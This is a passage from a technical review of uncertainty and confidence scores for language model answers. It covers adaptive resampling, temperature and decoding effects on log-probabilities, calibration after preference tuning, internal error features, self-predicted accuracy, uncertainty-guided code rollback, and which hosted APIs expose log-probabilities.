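Repeated sampling can also be limited to questions where a score from the first generation indicates high uncertainty. If the score flags a share $f$ of answers and each flagged question gets $N$ more samples, the average is $1+Nf$ generations per question. With $f=0.2$ and $N=10$, that is 3 generations, compared with 11 if every question were resampled. However, a wrong answer that the score rates as confident never gets the extra samples that might expose the error.

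Most existing systems decide how many samples to draw based on early agreement between answers. Adaptive self-consistency, which *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) reviews, samples one reasoning chain at a time and stops once enough answers agree. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) starts with two samples per question and spends the remaining budget on questions where they disagree. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so this signal can't rank the questions on which they agree. A token-probability score could rank them, and the method accepts signals other than agreement. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) chooses the number of samples before any reasoning, using a hidden state the model computes for the question.

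*Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both the agreement among answers and the confidence of each trace to decide when to stop sampling. For Gemma 3 4B on MATH500, average confidence over the least confident tenth of the windows separated right from wrong answers better than self-certainty did. Mallappa's results on a similar measure are a reason to check how much of that separation comes from length.

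*Concise-9B* (2026) provides measured savings. The baseline generates two traces and draws a third only if their answers disagree. The cheaper method gets its second opinion from the first trace. It interrupts the reasoning before the end, reads out the model's current answer at a cost of about 48 tokens, and samples further only when the answers don't match. The paper registered its tests in advance, and one of them had these results:

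| Strategy | Problems solved | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | 954 | 19,300 |
| Self-check, first setting | 972 | 24,500 |
| Self-check, second setting | 976 | 26,100 |
| Two traces, third if they disagree | 985 | 44,300 |

The first setting achieved 58% of the baseline's gain over a single trace with 21% of the extra tokens, and the second achieved 71% with 27%. The first setting solved fewer problems than the baseline, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (90% interval 1 to 25 fewer). The interval for the second setting's difference includes zero. The self-check has to continue generating from a partial chain, so the log-probabilities of a finished answer are not enough to run it.

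Combining signals can also improve the ranking when there is compute to spare. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's assessment of its own answer. In tests by Ou and colleagues on GSM8K with reasoning, it reached AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.930 for the two Qwen models, higher than those of any method in the table above. For DeepSeek-V3 on GSM8K without reasoning, it reached 0.810, compared with 0.690 for the best method using agreement alone. But for Llama-3.2-1B on TriviaQA without reasoning, BSDetector scored 0.450, while Deg scored 0.814. P(True) was also close to chance for that model (0.523), so adding a model's assessment of its own answer can make a good sampling score worse.

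## Experiments that vary decoding, training and access

The comparisons so far took each study's decoding rule, model and interface as given. Other experiments change one of these conditions and measure the effect on an uncertainty score or on how well it predicts errors. These experiments come closer to identifying causes than benchmark tests do, but changing the decoding rule or the training usually changes the answers too.

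### Probabilities before and after temperature

A program can record either the distribution at a temperature of 1 or the distribution from which the decoding rule draws. At step 2 of the three-token answer, the choice has a large effect:

| Recorded distribution | Probabilities | Surprisal of the top token (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.125, 0.125 | 0.93 | 1.25 |
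| Temperature 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Temperature 1, top two tokens only | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Temperature approaching 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's logits are the same in every row. Temperature can also change which of two steps looks more uncertain. Suppose one step's distribution splits evenly between two tokens, and another's gives 0.80 to one token and 0.01 to each of twenty others. Their entropies are 0.69 and 1.10 nats at a temperature of 1, but 0.69 and 0.03 nats at 0.5. A new threshold can't correct for this, because the ranking has changed.

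Scores are easiest to compare when they come from the distribution before temperature and truncation are applied. The open-source Transformers library can return either the raw logits or the values after both adjustments. Wu and colleagues decoded at a temperature of 0 and still obtained nonzero entropies, so they must have computed them before applying temperature.

For hosted models, the definitions of log-probability don't make clear whether the reported values include the effect of temperature. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for developers, defines a log-probability as the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token. Google Cloud's reference describes the probability "of a token appearing in the output". Neither definition mentions temperature, but the two probabilities would differ at any temperature other than 1.

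If an interface accepts a temperature, a developer can test whether it applies that temperature before reporting log-probabilities by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the log-probabilities for the first output token. The model computes the same logits both times, so a clear difference means the interface applies temperature first. Multiplying the reported log-probabilities by the temperature then restores the original gaps between the tokens' log-probabilities, but it can't recover tokens that truncation removed.

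### Nine decoding rules

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared nine deterministic decoding rules on question answering, summarisation, translation and code. They scored each answer by its total surprisal and by its mean token entropy.

A translation can be partly right, so they used the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead of AUROC. To compute it, a program rejects answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plots the average quality of the answers that remain. It repeats this with an oracle that always rejects the worst answer first. If $A$ is the area under each curve, then

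$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, 0 matches random rejection, and a negative value is worse than random. Suppose two of four answers are right, and the order from most to least uncertain is wrong, right, wrong, right. The average quality is 0.50 with all four answers, then 0.67, 0.50 and 1 after the program rejects one, two and three answers. These values average 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the oracle and 0.50 for random rejection, so the PRR is 0.57.

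The paper's formula divides the score's area by the oracle's. That ratio can't be negative when quality lies between 0 and 1, but many of the reported values are negative, so they were presumably calculated by subtracting the random area, as above.

The table gives the average PRR, multiplied by 100, for two models tuned on human or AI preferences:

| Decoding rule | Llama-3-8B, surprisal | Llama-3-8B, entropy | Zephyr-7B, surprisal | Zephyr-7B, entropy |
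|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 22.4 | 30.5 | 26.8 |
| Contrastive search | 24.0 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 28.1 |
| DoLa | 19.7 | 18.0 | 30.8 | 25.4 |
| Beam search | 14.0 | 4.2 | 26.5 | 22.5 |
| Diverse beam search | 12.8 | 3.5 | 23.9 | 18.7 |

Contrastive search picks a likely token but penalises candidates that resemble earlier text, which reduces repetition. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that it gives the best uncertainty estimates on average, because repetition makes models overconfident. In the table, it leads greedy decoding by at most 1.3 points. This lead could be noise, because the code result alone has a standard deviation of about 5 to 10 points, enough to move a seven-result average by roughly a point. For a third model, Llama-2-7B, the printed averages don't match the individual results, which average 24.6 for greedy decoding and 24.5 for contrastive search when the score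 is total surprisal.

Other decoding rules cause larger losses, partly because they alter the probabilities themselves. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers to favour factual tokens, lowered mean entropy on TriviaQA by 41% to 62% in the three models. For Llama-2, the average "surprisal" of a TriviaQA answer was 8 nats with greedy decoding and 1,752 with diverse beam search, which adds a penalty to keep its candidate answers different. With SLED, another rule meant to improve factual accuracy, it was −1,721. A surprisal can't be negative, so at least the SLED values are not the log-probabilities of answers.

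The experiment therefore mixes two effects, because the rules produce different answers and some of them also produce different scores for the same answer. Scoring every finished answer with the unmodified model's probabilities would separate the two effects.

On code, total surprisal from greedy decoding had a negative PRR for all three models (−11 to −31). This agrees with the near-chance AUROCs that Ou and colleagues found on the same programming problems.

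### Tuning on human preferences

Hashimoto et al. cite Kadavath et al. (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) as early evidence that tuning on human preferences can make a model's confidence less reliable. The same concern led Tian et al. to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

The training objectives suggest why this happens. Pretraining minimises the log score, which is strictly proper, so the best strategy is to match the true frequencies. If answer A is right 70% of the time in questions that the model can't tell apart, the model should give A a probability of 0.7. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead maximises a reward, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution $p_0$. With reward $r$ and penalty strength $\beta$, the best distribution is

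$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If a right answer gets a reward of 1, A's average reward is 0.7 and the alternative's is 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$, the probability of A rises from 0.7 to 0.992, but A is still right only 70% of the time, so calibration gets much worse. In this two-answer example, the new probability increases whenever the old one does, so questions keep their order and AUROC doesn't change.

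Hashimoto and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3-8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and after RLHF. RLHF lowered PRR on TriviaQA and tended to raise it on translation. They report no general sign that RLHF causes overconfidence by this measure, but PRR depends only on the ranking, so it would not detect the overconfidence in the example above.

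A version tuned with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, improved in fewer cases. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that DPO concentrates probability on the most likely token and so erases differences between the alternatives. The RLHF and DPO versions come from different projects, so they may differ in more than the training algorithm.

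More recent measurements show large calibration errors but rarely isolate their cause. Ou and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.22 to 0.52 for sequence probability on TriviaQA, but they tested each model at only one stage of training, and answer length probably inflated some of the errors. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, and found that lower entropy went with a more probable right answer only after tuning. Their comparison measures whether entropy and correctness move together, not calibration, but it is evidence that tuning does not always make a model's probabilities less informative.

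Sequence probability can't test the calibration of reasoning models, because their chains of thought are too long. A useful test would measure the probability of the final answer after the reasoning, as STEP does for multiple-choice questions.

### Internal features for uncertainty and for error

Better calibration alone would not identify confident errors, because a wrong answer and a right one can have the same probabilities. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between such answers inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features drawn from thousands.

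Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered half of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU. The researchers measured the entropy over the four answer options, called the quarter of answers with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the rest. They then looked for features that were more active in uncertain right answers than in confident right ones, and made the same comparison for confident wrong answers. To test what a feature does, they set it to zero and ran the rest of the model's computation.

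| Features associated with | Llama | Gemma | Effect of setting them to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | The worst single feature lowers accuracy by 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
| Error only | 255 | 3,778 | Accuracy changes by −0.03 and −0.01 points on average |
| Both | 102 | 934 | A screened subset raises accuracy by 1.1 and 0.2 points |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and error are distinct internal phenomena, but the evidence for a group of features associated only with errors is weak. They tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. If none of 10,000 features were related to errors, about 250 would still pass their criterion by chance. Setting these false positives to zero would also have no effect. When they divided the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error-only features stayed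 in that group, and most of the others moved to the group associated with both uncertainty and error.

Even real error features could appear inactive under this test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that a feature's correlation with a behaviour generally doesn't determine the effect of changing that feature. When they set single features to zero, predictions from the model's gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from correlations. Information about errors may also be spread across many features. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that in GPT-2, a small model, no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, whereas a linear probe on the whole hidden state explained more than 35%.

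A stronger result comes from the features associated with both uncertainty and error. Patel and colleagues chose which of Llama's 102 to remove in two ways, then tested the model on the other half of the questions:

| Condition | Features removed | Mean entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.82 | 61.9% |
| Removed if entropy fell and accuracy did not | 55 | 0.21 | 63.0% |
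| Removed if entropy fell | 86 | 0.22 | 51.1% |

The two interventions left the model with almost the same entropy but accuracies 12 points apart. Someone who saw only the average output entropy would conclude that both had made the model much more reliable. The experiment shows that a change inside a model can lower its entropy without making it more accurate. The paper doesn't report AUROCs after the removals, so entropy might still have ranked the modified model's answers well.

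In the original Llama model, output entropy was the best predictor of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.805. Three of the features associated with both reached 0.787, and the error-only features stayed near chance. Abstaining when the three features indicated a likely error raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, with the model still answering 53% of the questions. This did better than offering the model an "I don't know" option. It was not compared with abstaining on high entropy, which should do about as well given entropy's AUROC.

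### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability each would assign to the right option. The models received direct feedback on their errors. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics didn't appear in training.

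The correlation between the models' estimates and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the untrained models wrote a number while the trained ones gave their estimates through a linear probe.

Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained estimates measured. One candidate was output consistency, meaning here how concentrated the model's probabilities are over the answer options. It is calculated like Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence, with the options in place of the $K$ candidate tokens. It needs no repeated sampling. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the other three. Its consistency is 0.82, but its accuracy, as the study defines it, is 0.02.

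When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on medical questions, its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates were far higher than its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The arithmetic test problems were between the training categories in difficulty, so the model had trained on very similar problems.

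Estimates from models trained on arithmetic stopped tracking accuracy when the questions changed to science or medicine. On those questions, the estimates' correlation with consistency was on average 0.14 higher than their correlation with accuracy. The further a question was from the training data, the more the estimates tracked consistency instead of accuracy. The models had apparently learned which familiar kinds of question they get wrong, but not a general way to recognise their own errors.

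When the probe read the middle of the network instead of the end, the estimates still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. So the link with consistency didn't come from just copying the final output probabilities. All ten models are small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so a larger model that can check its work might learn more.

Both studies matter for any score built from output probabilities, because no such score can separate a confident error from a confident right answer if their traces are nearly identical. Yax and colleagues' models had access to their own hidden states and thousands of labelled examples, but on unfamiliar questions they still relied on a quantity close to an ordinary entropy score. This doesn't prove that hidden states lack information about confident errors, but a classifier that uses only log-probabilities has less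 information than those models had.

### Using uncertainty to decide where to go back

A score can also influence an answer while the model is writing it. Wu and colleagues tested this on code, where running the program provides a separate check for errors.

1. The model writes one line of code.
2. A program checks the syntax, runs the visible tests and looks for repetition.
3. If a check fails, the decoder returns to the reported error line and generates new code from there.
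4. If the report gives no usable line, or the same line has failed more than twice in a row, the decoder returns to the most uncertain statement so far.
5. The decoder lowers the probability of the path that failed, then continues.

The checks decide whether to go back, and uncertainty only helps to decide where. Wu and colleagues compared eight uncertainty signals with everything else fixed. Averaging their results over seven code models gives the share of problems solved in HumanEval and in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks:

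| Signal for choosing the statement | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 46.9% | 31.1% |
| Mean surprisal | 46.0% | 30.3% |
| Margin between the top two tokens | 45.6% | 30.1% |
| Gini impurity, $1-\sum_v p(v)^2$ | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| 1 minus the top probability, highest value | 44.0% | 29.4% |
| 1 minus the top probability, mean | 43.6% | 28.6% |
| Entropy averaged over five dropout passes | 43.6% | 28.7% |
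| Disagreement among five dropout passes | 42.0% | 28.3% |
| No rollback, restart with the same token budget | 29.7% | 20.7% |

The best and worst signals differ by 4.9 points on HumanEval, about 8 of its 164 problems, and even the worst scores 12 points higher than restarting. The two signals that need five extra passes at every token do no better than most of the single-pass signals. Highest token entropy has the best average on both benchmarks, but it isn't the best signal for every model.

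Most of the gain over restarting could come from the tests. In an ablation with CodeLlama-7B on HumanEval, ordinary decoding solved 23% of problems, rollback guided by the error reports solved 33%, and rollback guided by both the error reports and uncertainty solved 39%. Rollback guided by uncertainty alone solved 27%. Adding uncertainty to the error reports therefore gained about 6 points, or 10 problems, for one model on one benchmark.

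The decoder may not have needed entropy to get even this gain. In a separate run with equal budgets, the version that always returned to the error line made 72 rollbacks per problem, compared with 13 for the full method. It probably got stuck at the same lines, and going back to any earlier statement might have got it past them. A control that chose the earlier statement at random would test this.

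The most uncertain statement was within three lines of the program's reported error line in 86% of valid comparisons. But a valid comparison was possible for only 226 of these 1,346 rollbacks, and in a short function many randomly chosen statements would also be that close. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't compare entropy with other ways of choosing where to go back.

### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

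All of these experiments used models that the researchers could run themselves. A developer using a hosted model has only what the provider returns, and OpenAI and Google now return less for their newer models.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probability requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so they return no log-probabilities. The guide does not cover the later GPT-6.2 models.

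OpenAI's API lets developers request up to 20 log-probabilities per token. In a forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirmed that requesting 20 works with an older model, GPT-4.1 nano. According to OpenAI's reference, log-probabilities are attached to the assistant's visible message and reasoning is available only in encrypted form, so a developer can't compute an entropy curve for the hidden reasoning.

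Google's guide demonstrates log-probabilities on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that this was intended and that log-probabilities "are no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than formal documentation, and this one doesn't cover Gemini 4. Google Cloud's reference still describes the request fields, but that doesn't mean every model supports them. Another user reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* that Google's newer Interactions API omits the fields.

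Both companies have also restricted control over decoding. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. The documentation for Firebase, Google's app platform, lists temperature, top-k, top-p and the number of candidate answers as unsupported for the latest general-use Gemini models (*モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*).

| Limit | Methods it rules out | Methods that remain |
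|---|---|---|
| No log-probabilities | All static and trajectory scores, and classifiers such as HALT, LOS-Net and WEPR | Stated confidence and agreement among sampled texts |
| At most 20 log-probabilities per token | Exact entropy, self-certainty, and scores that need raw logits or hidden states | Surprisal, approximate entropy and JSD, and most log-probability classifiers |
| No log-probabilities for hidden reasoning | EDIS, window confidence and entropy slopes over the reasoning | The same scores over visible text |
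| No control over temperature | A guaranteed greedy trace for G-NLL, and sampling at a chosen temperature | Scores of whatever answer the model gives, if log-probabilities are available |

The limit of 20 candidates does the least harm, because Chen and colleagues' score and the trained classifiers perform almost as well under it. First-token confidence with $K=100$ would need a smaller $K$ and a new threshold.

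If a model allows reasoning to be turned off, as GPT-6.1 Terra does, a developer can ask for step-by-step working in the visible answer and score that text as the trace. The answer may be less accurate than one written after hidden reasoning. If a model returns no log-probabilities, the developer could run its text through an open-weight model with teacher forcing, but the log-probabilities would then come from an auxiliary model, as in most of the HALT evidence.
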